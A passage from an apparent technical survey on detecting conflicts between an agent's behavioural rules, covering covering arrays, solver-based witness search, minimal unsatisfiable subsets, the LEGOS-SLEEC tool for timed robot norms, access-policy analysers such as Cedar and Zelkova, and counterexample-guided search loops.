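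The definition of a covering array has to change accordingly. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) requires every row to satisfy the constraints and every *valid* combination of t values to appear in some row. In its example, a system has three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases, and one constraint rules out two of the 36 configurations. Nine rows cover all the valid pairs, which is the minimum because the operating systems and browsers alone form nine pairs.

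Generating rows first and removing the invalid ones afterwards works poorly when there are many constraints. Yang and colleagues point out that this approach has the most trouble at the end, when it searches blindly for valid rows to cover the last few combinations. A constraint-aware generator never generates an invalid row. In their program, each possible value of a factor has a variable that is 1 if the row uses that value and 0 if it doesn't. To forbid a combination of p values, the program requires their variables to add up to at most p − 1. For the flagged guest, the variables for "guest" and "flagged" can add up to at most 1.

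One trial used the settings of a 5G base station, with four factors of four values each. One combination was forbidden because the simplest signal encoding cannot use the widest band, and one combination of three values had to appear. The program covered every required combination with 21 rows out of a possible 256.

A generator also needs the constraints implied by the ones it is given. If only account holders can have a flag, and every account has an email address, then a flagged customer without an email address is impossible, even though no written constraint rules it out directly. Serra and colleagues derive these implied constraints before they start generating rows. A generator that skips this step may try to cover a pair that no valid row can contain.

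Forbidding some combinations of values can raise or lower the minimum number of rows. Serra and colleagues show this with five two-valued factors, which need six rows when no combinations are forbidden. If the fourth factor cannot be 1 while the fifth is 0, the minimum is still six. Also forbidding that combination for the third and fifth factors lowers the minimum to five, and adding the same constraint for the second and fifth raises it to six again. Each constraint leaves fewer rows to choose from, which tends to increase the number needed, but it also removes a pair that the array would otherwise have to cover.

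A covering array needs more rows when facts exclude one another. Suppose a customer contacts the shop by phone, email or chat, but never by two at once. Treated as three yes-or-no factors, the channels need only three rows, one for each. If we add one independent fact, such as the flag, every channel has to appear once with it and once without it, so the minimum doubles to six. With n channels the minimum is at least 2n, so it grows linearly with the number of channels rather than logarithmically.

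In *How Low Can We Go?*, Krupke, Perk and colleagues (2025) found large differences of this kind in real software. They proved that a system with 1,179 on-off features needs 1,872 rows at strength 2, compared with 14 if there were no constraints. But a version of the FreeBSD operating system with 1,397 features and almost three times as many constraints needs somewhere between 30 and 41 rows. A shop therefore can't predict the size of its test plan from the number of facts or the number of constraints alone.

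A false constraint does more harm here than a missing one, which at least produces a strange row that a tester may notice. If someone tells the generator that flagged accounts can never ask for refunds, perhaps because the website hides the refund button from them, arrays of every strength will leave out the kettle customer. That customer can still write to the agent and ask for a refund.

### Greedy, annealing and exact methods

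IPOG and most other widely used tools are greedy, meaning they make the choice that looks best at each step and keep it. They are fast but wasteful near the end. When Yang and colleagues ran two greedy tools, PICT and Jenny, on 100 random systems, the last 10% of pairs took up about 40% of the rows.

*Simulated annealing* starts with a full-size table that still misses some combinations and changes it at random, sometimes accepting a worse table to avoid getting stuck. Tabu search, a related method, avoids undoing its recent changes. Exact methods use an optimisation program to solve the whole problem at once and can also prove that no smaller array exists, but they soon become too slow as the problem grows. Yang and colleagues' single large model could not handle ten factors with five values each within an hour.

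Their own method is a compromise. It keeps most of the rows from a greedy tool, uses exact optimisation to choose each remaining row, and finally removes rows that have become redundant. For ten factors with ten values each, where no array can have fewer than 100 rows, they compare these sizes (here their method chose every row itself, without a greedy start):

| Method | Rows |
|---|---|
| IPOG (greedy) | 176 |
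| PICT (greedy) | 170 |
| Particle swarm (random search) | 170 |
| Jenny (greedy) | 157 |
| Genetic algorithm (random search) | 157 |
| Yang and colleagues (exact choice of each row) | 151 |

The new method does not always produce the smallest array. On one benchmark with factors of different sizes, it needed 35 rows and Jenny needed 31. Its gains on large systems are also small for the time they take. Keeping 90% of PICT's rows made the final array 1.5% smaller than PICT's, in a median of 35 seconds. Keeping 80% made it 2.9% smaller but took about an hour and a half.

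Krupke and colleagues repeatedly remove part of an array and search for the smallest replacement. To find out how much improvement is possible, they look for a set of value pairs, no two of which fit into the same valid row. Each of these pairs needs its own row, so the number of pairs is a lower bound on the size of any array. On 47 real and example systems, the best earlier greedy tool typically needed over 40% more rows than the lower bound. The new arrays were on average 22% smaller than the smallest found by any earlier tool in the comparison, and 63% of them were provably optimal.

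Annealing performed well in Serra and colleagues' comparison, which used 300 random problems with 10 to 50 two-valued factors and a limit of 30 minutes for each. When both methods finished, their new heuristic never produced a larger array than annealing, and its array was smaller in 26 cases. But the heuristic ran out of time on 13 problems, while annealing did so on only one. The heuristic solved more than twice as many problems as their exact methods, and whenever an exact method finished, the heuristic's array was the same size.

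In *Using Reasoning Models to Generate Search Heuristics that Solve Open Instances*, Rosin (2025) instead had language models write the search programs. These programs settled open cases in 7 of 16 classical design problems but made no progress on covering arrays, which researchers had already worked on for decades. The best model in that experiment, o3-mini, dates from early 2025, so current models may well do better.

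For finding rule conflicts, the choice of strength matters more than the choice of method. For 40 factors, going from strength 2 to strength 3 roughly triples the random-row bound, while the better methods save perhaps a fifth of the rows. That saving is worthwhile if a person must read every conversation the tests produce. If a program checks the results in seconds, a greedy array of higher strength is the better choice.

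### How many conditions software faults need

Testers of ordinary software cannot know how many conditions trigger a fault they haven't found yet, so they use earlier faults as a guide. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, collected reports from several kinds of software and counted how many conditions had to hold together to cause each failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two.

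| Software | Evidence | Conditions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 recalls | At most two in 97%, never more than four |
| Mozilla browser and Apache server | Bug reports | One or two in over 70%, never more than six |
| NASA scientific data system | 329 error reports | Never more than six |
| NASA spacecraft planner | Pairwise tests | Pairs found over 80% of some bug types, about half of others |

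Later summaries broadly agree. Qin and colleagues report that pairwise testing could detect over 70% of the faults in such studies, and strength-3 testing about 90%. According to Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), pairwise testing could detect between 50% and 97% of faults, depending on the study. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where much of this research took place, calls the pattern the "interaction rule". Its web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends strengths of 4 to 6 for strong assurance, but says they do not guarantee finding every defect.

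The figures have weaknesses. Only 109 of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices had enough detail for a count. Some browser and server reports did not make clear which conditions were necessary, so the researchers assumed that all of them were, and a few of the high counts may be too high. The data are also biased in the other direction, because a failure database contains only failures that somebody ran into, and a fault that needs seven conditions may not have caused a failure yet.

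Kuhn and colleagues found that faults in released products took fewer conditions to trigger than faults in software still under development. Faults triggered by simple combinations can evidently survive testing and release, though one might expect mostly obscure ones to remain.

### Whether the fault data apply to rules

Software faults and conflicts between an agent's rules probably have some similarity. One medical device failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes the corresponding fault as a program condition that joins two comparisons with "and". A rule's trigger has the same form, and people write both, so neither is likely to contain many conditions.

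But a single condition of this kind can trigger a software fault, whereas a conflict requires the triggers of at least two rules. If two rules each depend on two facts and share none, their conflict needs four facts. Three such rules need six, the highest count in the software data. Rules can share facts, as R2 and R4 do, which lowers the count. The refund agent's first conflict still needs three facts, so the 97% figure for medical devices is no reason to trust pairwise tests of a rule set.

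Kuhn and colleagues also limit their conclusion to software whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events and whose inputs have few distinct values. Agents often meet neither condition. The curtain rules depend on when things happened, R3 depends on what the agent has just done, and a customer can ask for a refund in many different ways. Sorting messages into "asks for a refund" and "does not ask" assumes that all messages in a group have the same effect, and a borderline complaint may not fit either group.

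Failures are also harder to recognise than a crash, because an agent that meets the kettle customer may, for example, refuse politely, and the conversation may look normal. A covering array can supply the situation, but it doesn't help establish that the agent had no way to obey both rules.

Rules are easier to test than programs in one respect, though, because their triggers are written in the text, while the conditions that cause an unknown bug can't be read in advance. A tester can count the distinct facts in the combined trigger of each pair of rules and set the strength to the largest count. For R1 to R4 the largest count is three, and finding it takes no statistics about medical devices. Statistics could help only with facts that the rules don't mention, such as whether a reviewer is on duty, and the software studies did not measure those.

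## Using a solver to construct a conflict situation

A solver can both construct a situation and show that the agent cannot obey every rule in it, which a covering array cannot do. Given the rules as formulas, the solver searches for facts under which every possible action breaks at least one rule. Any such facts it finds are a witness, a concrete example showing that the rules can conflict.

### The query for R1 and R2

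In a conflict, no action satisfies all the responses, which is the same as saying that every action breaks at least one of them. The second wording is more convenient for a solver:

∃s [ E(s) ∧ T₁(s) ∧ T₂(s) ∧ ∀a ( P(s, a) → ¬Q₁(s, a) ∨ ¬Q₂(s, a) ) ]

The solver looks for a situation s that can occur, where the triggers of R1 and R2 both hold and every action a available to the agent violates R1's response or R2's. P(s, a) means that the agent can do a in s. It includes background knowledge about actions, such as the fact that telling a flagged customer the true reason reveals the flag. For R3, whose trigger is something the agent does, the translator uses the whole rule, pass → tell, instead of only the response.

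The query must require that every action breaks a rule. If it required only that *some* action does, the solver could return a case in which a customer has a valid claim and the agent refuses to pay, which is disobedience rather than a conflict between rules. Anand and colleagues had a related difficulty with MANTRA. When they asked Z3 for a trace that passed the checks but violated the world model as a whole, it could return traces that did not show where the checks and the model differed.

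For R1 and R2, a person can solve the query on paper. The facts are *asked*, *age* and *flag*, and the environment constraint is that *age* is at least 0. The two rules mention only two actions, paying and passing the case on, so the agent has four options:

| Pay | Pass on | The option breaks a rule if |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | flag |
| Yes | No | flag |
| No | Yes | asked ∧ age ≤ 30 |
| No | No | flag, or asked ∧ age ≤ 30 |

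A witness must make all four options fail. Both options that include paying fail only if the account carries a flag. Passing the case on without paying fails only if the customer has asked for a refund on a recent purchase. Under those conditions, doing neither fails as well. The remaining formula contains no "for all":

age ≥ 0 ∧ age ≤ 30 ∧ asked ∧ flag

A solver finds values immediately, perhaps *asked* true, *flag* true and *age* 0. Any whole number from 0 to 30 works for *age*, so the kettle customer is one of 31 witnesses that differ only in the age of the purchase. A tester who wants a particular witness can add a line such as *age* = 30, which tests the limit in R1.

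The number of options doubles with each added yes-or-no action, and the options can't all be listed if the agent may choose any amount of money or any time to act. A solver then has to cover every action without a full list, either by repeatedly guessing a situation and checking it or by using a shortcut that depends on the form of the rules.

### What "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" mean here

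If the solver finds values, anyone can check the witness by going through the agent's options for that one customer. If it answers "unsatisfiable", it has proved that no values work. The shop can use such a proof to test a repair. Suppose it adds the exception for flagged accounts to R1:

asked ∧ age ≤ 30 ∧ ¬flag → pay

With the exception added, passing the case on without paying breaks a rule only if the account is not flagged, and paying breaks a rule only if it is flagged. An account cannot be both, so the query is unsatisfiable. The exception therefore resolves the conflict for purchases of every age, including ages that a covering array would not have contained.

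The proof covers only what is in the query. This query omits R3 and R4, so their conflict with R2 remains. A false environment constraint can also hide a conflict, as it can in a covering array. For example, if E(s) states that flagged accounts never ask for refunds, the query for the original R1 and R2 is also unsatisfiable. Some solvers can also return "unknown" or run out of time, and neither result shows whether a conflict exists.

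### Finding out which rules clash

A witness for a set of 40 rules shows that some of them conflict, but the people who have to repair the rules need to know which ones. They can find out by holding the facts of the witness constant and looking for a *minimal unsatisfiable subset* of the rules. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) defines this, for constraints of any kind, as a subset whose members cannot all be satisfied together, but which becomes satisfiable if any one member is removed. The facts must be held constant first because R1 to R4 can all be satisfied in other situations, such as when an unflagged customer asks for nothing.

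The agent can't obey all four rules with the kettle customer. A simple procedure keeps the line about telling and revealing as fixed background, drops each rule in turn, and reruns the solver. If the remaining rules still contradict each other, the dropped rule stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in.

| Rule dropped | Rules left | Can the agent obey them? | What happens to the dropped rule |
|---|---|---|---|
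| R1 | R2, R3, R4 | No | Stays out |
| R2 | R3, R4 | Yes | Goes back |
| R3 | R2, R4 | Yes | Goes back |
| R4 | R2, R3 | Yes | Goes back |

After four queries, the procedure returns R2, R3 and R4. It misses the clash between R1 and R2, which affects the same customer. If it had started with R4 and worked backwards, it would have dropped R4 and R3 and returned R1 and R2. A group is minimal if it contains no surplus rule, even when a smaller conflicting group exists. Each run returns only one group, so a tester who wants every clash needs a method that lists them all.

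The complete list also shows which repairs would be enough. A *minimal correction set* is a group of rules whose removal makes the rest satisfiable and which contains no unnecessary rule. Every correction set must include at least one rule from every minimal unsatisfiable subset, a link that *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025) describes and many listing methods use. For the kettle customer, the correction sets are R2 alone, R1 with R3, and R1 with R4. A manager who adds an exception to R1 must therefore still relax one of the other rules, while a change to R2 could resolve both conflicts. The calculation does not determine whether the shop can safely weaken its fraud rule.

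This assumes that adding a rule never removes a contradiction. Priorities violate that assumption if they are listed as separate rules. R1 and R2 contradict each other for the kettle customer, but R1, R2 and "R2 takes priority over R1" do not. So the translator has to build priorities and exceptions into the formulas of the rules they affect before looking for minimal subsets.

### Rules with deadlines

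The refund formulas don't represent the order of events, so they cannot express the dressing robot's curtain rules. Feng and colleagues wrote those rules to explain N-Check, a method for finding conflicts among rules with time limits. They built N-Check into a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC. SLEEC stands for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind the rules.

The rule language distinguishes *events*, which happen at a moment, from *measures*, which the robot can read at any time. A request to open the curtains is an event, and whether the patient is underdressed is a measure. A rule has this form:

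> **when** OpenCurtainRequest **then** OpenCurtain **within** 30 minutes **unless** underDressed

The response can also be negative, as in "not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes", and an "otherwise" clause can give the robot a fallback if it misses a deadline. Before the analysis, the program turns exceptions into conditions, so "unless underDressed" becomes "and not underDressed" in the trigger.

A *trace* lists the moments at which something happens, with the time, the events and the values of the measures at each. A rule has a vacuous conflict if no trace that obeys all the rules triggers it. It has a situational conflict if some trace breaks no rule up to the moment that triggers it, but every continuation from that moment breaks at least one rule.

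To check for a vacuous conflict, the solver looks for one trace that triggers the rule and obeys every rule in the set. In this check, an "unsatisfiable" result means there is a conflict. A satisfying trace rules out this kind of conflict, but it shows only that the rule can be followed along with the others in at least one case. R1 would pass because some customers have no flag.

The check for a situational conflict is much harder, because it asks for a history after which *every* continuation fails. In the curtain example, let the call for support come at minute c and the request at minute q, with the curtains still closed. The robot has until minute c + 40 to open them, and the ban on opening them lasts until minute q + 30. It has no chance to open them if the deadline comes no later than the end of the ban:

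c + 40 ≤ q + 30, or q − c ≥ 10

If the gap is 40 minutes or more, the robot has already missed its deadline, so the history contains a breach and does not count. The rules therefore conflict when the request comes at least 10 but less than 40 minutes after the call. A solver obtains this range from the numbers in the rules. In the earlier example the gap was exactly 10 minutes, the shortest that produces a conflict.

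The robot could have avoided this conflict by opening the curtains in the first ten minutes. It still meets the definition of a conflict, because the rules allowed the robot to wait. Whoever repairs the rules can either add an exception to the ban or shorten the deadline for opening the curtains.

### How N-Check avoids trying every continuation

In the curtain calculation, two deadlines were enough to rule out every future. N-Check generalises this by giving each obligation a status that depends on the history so far:

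- An obligation is *active* if it has begun and the agent has neither met nor broken it.
- An active obligation is *forced* if the agent has no alternative left, such as a fallback it could still use.
- An active obligation is *blocked* if a forced obligation makes it impossible. A ban blocks a duty if it lasts at least until the duty's deadline, and a duty blocks a ban if its deadline comes no later than the end of the ban.

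When the request arrives at minute 11, the duty to open the curtains and the ban on opening them are both active. Neither has a fallback, so both are forced, and each blocks the other. The solver only has to find a history in which a rule's trigger holds while its response is blocked, which is an ordinary satisfiability problem. It doesn't need to check every possible continuation of that history, because each obligation in this language covers a single unbroken stretch of time.

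The definitions are circular, since whether an obligation is forced depends on whether its alternatives are blocked, and whether an obligation is blocked depends on which others are forced. For example, if the opening rule ended with "otherwise alert the staff within 5 minutes", the duty to open would no longer be forced unless another rule blocked alerting the staff. Feng and colleagues use LEGOS, the satisfiability checker inside their tool, to resolve this. It expands the definitions only as far as a particular history requires.

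They also prove that the method is *sound*, meaning that every conflict it reports is real for the rules as written in the language. For a blocked duty, any continuation that meets the duty must contain the required event before the deadline. A ban covers all of that time, so the event would break it, and because the ban is forced, the agent has no permitted way to meet the duty. The argument for a blocked ban is the same in reverse.

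The method doesn't find every conflict, however. It misses what Feng and colleagues call *transitive* conflicts, in which nothing blocks the response yet but obeying one rule will start another obligation that can't be met. The refund agent's three-rule conflict is of this kind. Suppose the shop gave its rules time limits:

- When a flagged case opens, pass it on within 5 minutes.
- When a flagged case moves to a reviewer, reveal the flag within 5 minutes.
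- When a flagged case opens, do not reveal the flag within 60 minutes.

The situational check reports no conflict at the start of the conversation because nothing forbids passing the case on. Once the agent has passed the case on, it must reveal the flag, which the ban already forbids. The tool would then report a conflict between the second and third rules but omit the first rule, which led the agent into the conflict. The check for vacuous conflicts gives a better answer here because no trace with a flagged case obeys all three rules. However, it would not catch a transitive conflict that arises only with particular timings.

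Feng and colleagues give an abstract example with four rules. An event must happen within a short period and, no matter when it happens, it starts a ban that leaves no time for another duty. To prove that conflict, a solver would have to cover every possible moment for the event, which brings back the "for all" that the shortcut removed. They leave this for future work. An empty list of situational conflicts therefore does not prove that none exist, whereas the check for vacuous conflicts reports a conflict exactly when one exists.

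After finding a situational conflict, LEGOS-SLEEC gives the solver the history as fixed facts and has it prove that no trace can obey the rules. The proof shows which rules and clauses cause the contradiction. In one example, a patient falls at the moment the robot calls for support. One rule makes the robot keep a fallen patient company unless the patient can hear, and another forbids keeping the patient company after a call for support. The tool prints the two events, the values of the measures and the blocked response, and highlights the conflicting clauses.

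### Twenty conflicts in nine sets of rules

Feng and colleagues tried the method on nine systems. For each system, one or two technical people worked with one to four others, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist. The groups wrote 233 rules in total, 15 to 39 per system, and reviewed them by hand before running the tool.

The tool found no vacuous conflicts and 20 situational ones:

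| System | Rules | Situational conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-attention manager | 28 | 8 |
| Car that gives way to emergency vehicles | 19 | 4 |
| Home-care robot | 39 | 3 |
| Forest-protection robot | 15 | 3 |
| Dressing robot | 31 | 1 |
| Hospital triage robot | 26 | 1 |
| Three other systems | 75 | 0 |

The people who wrote the rules judged all 20 conflicts relevant. Each conflict involved two or three rules, and the situation constrained only two or three of the 20 to 33 measures the system could read. Conflicts that depend on so few measures are easy for a reader to overlook, and a manual review had missed all 20.

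The small numbers count only measures, so they don't show that covering arrays of strength 2 or 3 are enough. Events and the time between them also matter, as in the curtain rules. The counts of rules may also be too low, because the method cannot detect transitive conflicts, which tend to involve more rules.

Feng and colleagues attribute the absence of vacuous conflicts to the manual review, and an older checker also found none. But this result holds only for the formulas, which left out part of what the robots' designers knew. In the RAINCOAT study, vacuous conflicts appeared only once the solver had the missing relations between events.

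The evaluation has other limits, most of which Feng and colleagues state themselves. The people who wrote the rules also co-authored the paper and judged whether the reports were useful, although they worked separately from the method's developers. There was no control group. Several systems were already in use or at the prototype stage, so their designers had probably removed many conflicts earlier. The 20 conflicts show that the method finds real problems in carefully reviewed rules, but they give little idea of how common conflicts are in general.

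### Making the reports usable

Users of the first version complained that its reports contained too much. The tool printed the value of every measure at every moment in the history, including many measures unrelated to the conflict. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that prints only the measures in the triggers and exceptions of the conflicting rules, which removed more than 80% of the values. The new version also has an editor that completes names and marks mistakes, such as undefined events.

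Four people from different professions tried both versions. Each resolved a situational conflict in 23% to 60% less time with the new one, but on a different set of rules, and the editor's automatic completion accounts for part of the gain. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) instead uses a language model to explain the result in plain words, but for an older checker that compares rules two at a time.

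An understandable report can still lead to an incomplete repair. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a home-care robot that must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If it finds the user on the floor and the user refuses help, it must not call for the next four minutes. The rules conflict if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the refusal, because the ban then outlasts the deadline. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute.

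That repair works if the fall comes before the alarm. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0, and at minute 1 the robot, which has not yet called, finds a user on the floor who refuses help. The one-minute ban lasts until minute 2, which is also the deadline for the call, so the rules still conflict. Running the solver again after the repair would reveal this case, and an explicit exception for smoke alarms would remove the conflict in both cases.

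Some conflicts appear only when the rules include what the system needs in order to function. Feng and colleagues had found no conflicts in the rules for a network of body sensors that monitors patients. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) returned to this system and automatically translated its goals and tasks into rules as well. LEGOS-SLEEC then reported a situational conflict in which a patient withdraws consent to data processing, but switching off the sensors would compromise the system. Choosing a remedy required knowledge of what patients and the system could tolerate, so two requirements experts and the system's engineer used the report to negotiate a solution. They dropped a restriction on tracking patients outdoors and added rules for anonymising the data and changing how the system transmits it.

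### What solvers can establish about access-control policies

Software engineers have used similar methods for two decades on access-control policies, which contain rules that permit or forbid requests, such as a user's request to read a file or change a record. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. The older policy language for Amazon's cloud services, AWS, works the same way.

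When a permission and a ban apply to the same request, the language always enforces the ban. Every request therefore has exactly one outcome, and there is no conflict in the sense used for the refund agent. Because the policy determines the decision, the solver doesn't have to consider every action the agent might take. It only has to search for a request with a surprising outcome.

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented an early tool called Margrave. It represents a policy as a *decision diagram*, a compact graph of yes-or-no questions that ends in "permit", "deny" or "not applicable". In the paper's example, a university wants to ensure that nobody can both assign and receive final grades. Its policy lets faculty assign them and students receive them. Margrave finds a counterexample, a faculty member who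 is also a student. After a constraint is added to separate these roles, the university lets relatives of faculty take courses, and Margrave finds another counterexample, a professor married to another professor.

Margrave can also compare two versions of a policy, which is useful when nobody has written down what the policy should guarantee. When a careless change gave teaching assistants the same rights as faculty, the comparison listed eight newly permitted requests. Four of them involved final grades, which the change should not have affected. An example in Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis* is closer to a rule conflict. Two versions of a conference's policy give different decisions for a reviewer who has been assigned a paper but has a conflict of interest with it, and the tool returns that reviewer and paper.

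Amazon's Zelkova turns comparisons between access policies into SMT queries. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, gives an example with two policies for a course. Under policy X, students may read the exam, and teaching assistants may read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. To check that Y allows everything X allows, the solver looks for a request that X permits and Y refuses, and finds none. Y permits many requests that X refuses, because Y makes the folder public and would let a stranger read the class list.

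When comparing two policies, the version of Zelkova in the paper reported only whether one was less permissive than, more permissive than, equivalent to or incomparable with the other. It did not yet return a request that the two policies treated differently, though this was planned. Cedar's analysis returns such a request. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) rewrite the rules of a to-do-list application and check whether the new rules are equivalent to the old ones. The solver finds an intern who could see a list of his own to-do lists under the old rules but cannot under the new ones. The result includes the request and the data about users and groups for which the two sets of rules give different decisions, so a developer can run it as a test.

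Cedar's tools can also look for flaws within one set of rules. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists three kinds: permissions that have no effect because a ban covers all of their requests, conditions that can never hold, and policies that refuse every request of a certain type. In its main example, a photo-sharing service splits one rule into three. One lets owners view their photos, one lets everyone view image files, and one bans access to private files. Comparing the new rules with the original shows that they are stricter, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. Moving the exception for private files into the public permission fixes the error, and the solver then proves that the corrected rules are equivalent to the original.

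This example also shows that a fixed priority can hide contradictions between rules. The owner's permission contradicts the ban on private files, and the language resolved the contradiction without a warning. If the shop declared that bans always take priority, R2 would override R1 in the same way. The kettle customer would get no refund, and nobody would notice unless they compared the result with what the shop had intended.

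### Why restricted languages give dependable answers

Solvers handle access-control languages well because these languages lack many features of ordinary programming languages. The AWS language, for example, has no loops and no arithmetic beyond comparing numbers. Even so, the general solvers that Zelkova used could not handle text patterns with several wildcards, so Backes and colleagues added a specialised solver for patterns. If no solver finishes in time, or a policy contains something the translation does not support, Zelkova returns "unknown".

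Cedar's designers chose its features so that the solver's formulas would always belong to a class for which a definite answer exists. Groups of users made this harder because they can belong to other groups. Cutler and colleagues show that, without a constraint on group membership, a solver may report a case in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A, which Cedar does not allow. Stating the constraint "for all teams" would exclude this case but can make the solver time out or return "unknown". A Cedar rule can refer to only a limited number of teams, so the translation includes the constraint for only those teams.

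Cedar's analysis gives a stronger result than N-Check's. If it reports a difference between two policies, a real request demonstrates that difference, and if it reports none, there is none. According to AWS, a computer-checked proof written in the language Lean establishes both guarantees for the translation. The guarantees apply to the rules in the file, but the policy's author may have written the wrong rule.

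This method can handle the refund agent's simpler conflict. *AutoCedar* (2026) relies on the fact that many requirements can themselves be written as Cedar policies. Here, R1 becomes a policy that permits exactly the payments the shop must make, and R2 becomes a policy that permits every payment except those to flagged accounts. If the first policy permits a payment that the second refuses, the agent must both make it and not make it. The solver's counterexample is a flagged customer with a recent purchase and a refund request.

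The conflict among R2, R3 and R4 doesn't fit this form because an access-control policy applies to each request separately, while this conflict depends on the connections between passing a case on, telling the customer the reason and revealing the flag. For this conflict, the shop still needs the full solver query, which covers all of the agent's actions together.

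## Search loops that learn from each failed candidate

When an agent has too many possible actions to list, a search loop can still look for a witness by considering actions only as they come up.

Two solvers take turns. The first proposes a situation that can occur, and the second looks for an action that obeys all the rules there. If the second solver finds one, the situation is not a witness, and the first solver gets a new constraint requiring that action to break a rule or be unavailable in every later proposal. If the second solver proves that no such action exists, the situation is a witness. If the first solver can no longer satisfy all the constraints, the rules do not conflict.

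### Four candidates for R1 and R2

For the refund agent, the loop could run like this:

| Candidate | Action that obeys both rules | Constraint on all later candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No request, no flag | Do nothing | flag ∨ (asked ∧ age ≤ 30) |
| 2. Request, 9-day-old purchase, no flag | Pay, do not pass on | flag |
| 3. Flag, no request | Pass on, do not pay | asked ∧ age ≤ 30 |
| 4. Request, 9-day-old purchase, flag | None | The candidate is a witness |

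Each constraint states when the action just found would break a rule, and matches that option's condition in the earlier paper solution. The fourth candidate must meet all three constraints, which leads to the kettle customer. The second solver must then rule out every action, including the combination of paying and passing the case on, which had not come up before.

If the shop has added the exception for flagged accounts to R1, the first three candidates get the same answers, but the third constraint becomes asked ∧ age ≤ 30 ∧ ¬flag. The second constraint still requires a flag, so no fourth candidate exists, which proves that the two rules no longer conflict.

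### When the loop must stop

The second solver never gives the same answer twice, because every earlier answer breaks a rule or is unavailable in the new candidate. With n yes-or-no actions, the loop therefore ends after at most 2ⁿ answers. It also ends if the number of situations is finite, because each failed candidate is excluded. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) notes that such a loop must end for formulas over finitely many yes-or-no variables. In the worst case, the loop saves no work over the full list, but it saves the most when a few actions are right in many situations.

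The loop may run forever if a value such as a price has no upper limit. Suppose a rule requires the agent to pay a customer at least the purchase price, in whole pounds. The first solver proposes a price of £1, and the second returns a payment of £1. That payment is too small for any higher price, so the first solver proposes £2, then £3, and so on. The agent can always obey the rule by paying the price, but the loop never proves this. Setting a maximum price of £500 would guarantee that the loop ends. So would letting the second solver return the formula "pay the price", which obeys the rule at every price.

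The second solver must also be able to prove that no action obeys the rules. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) points out that some such loops use a checker that can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. In a search for conflicts, a checker that tried actions at random could miss the one that obeys the rules, and the loop would report a conflict that does not exist.

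### From unfinished programs to conflicting rules

The loop comes from research on writing programs automatically. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau et al., 2006), a programmer writes a "sketch", a program with gaps, and separately specifies what the finished program should do. One solver fills the gaps so that the program works on the inputs tried so far. Another looks for an input on which the program fails. If it finds one, the first solver tries again with that input included. Solar-Lezama calls this method *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, or CEGIS, in *Program sketching* (2012).

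A search for conflicts has the same logical form as CEGIS, which seeks a program that works for every input. The conflict search seeks a situation in which every action breaks at least one rule, so an action that obeys all the rules is a counterexample to a candidate situation.

Engineers now also apply the idea to AI coding agents. In *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026), an accepted counterexample records the rule that a repair must preserve and a known bad repair that an automatic check must reject. The shop could store the kettle customer's case the same way and rerun it whenever someone edits the rules.

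### Correcting the model after a spurious witness

*Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* has a similar name but learns which details its model of a system needs. Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced it in 2000 for model checking, which searches a system's possible states for errors. The search starts with a model that leaves out detail and so permits some situations that cannot occur. If a reported error turns out to be impossible, the program adds enough detail to exclude it and searches again.

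Imagine a different shop that flags individual purchases, and only after the buyer's bank disputes the payment, which never happens before day 40. To keep the search fast, a simplified model replaces the age of the purchase with a yes-or-no fact, *recent*, and leaves out when flags appear. One refinement then goes as follows:

1. The search reports a request for a recent, flagged purchase.
2. A check against the full model looks for a matching age. *Recent* requires at most 30 days and the flag requires at least 40, so the witness is spurious.
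3. The program adds recent → ¬flag to the simplified model.
4. A new search finds no conflict between R1 and R2.

This refinement corrects the description of the shop, whereas the constraints in the four-candidate loop only record which situations the agent can handle. The simplified model must also include every real situation and give the agent only actions it has. Otherwise, the search can miss a conflict, and no spurious witness will reveal the mistake.

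### Searching for boundary conditions

Requirements engineers have used search to find whole classes of conflict situations. Each class is described by a boundary condition, which is a formula about sequences of events. Under that condition, it must be impossible to satisfy all the goals together, but possible to satisfy the rest if any one goal is dropped. The condition also can't simply be the negation of the goals. There are infinitely many candidate formulas.

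Degiovanni and colleagues' 2016 method derives boundary conditions from a *tableau*, a graph of the ways the goals can be satisfied over time, but this graph soon becomes too large. *A Genetic Algorithm for Goal-Conflict Identification* (Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues, 2018) evolves formulas instead. Its program starts with all the parts of the goals and domain facts, and their negations. It then repeatedly combines formulas, changes them at random and keeps those with the highest scores. Using a solver to check each formula, the program gives one point if the formula rules out satisfying all the goals, up to one more point for the goals whose removal makes the rest satisfiable again, and half a point if the formula is not the plain negation of the goals. Shorter formulas get a small bonus. A failed candidate that meets some of the requirements can therefore be kept and used to build a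 better one.

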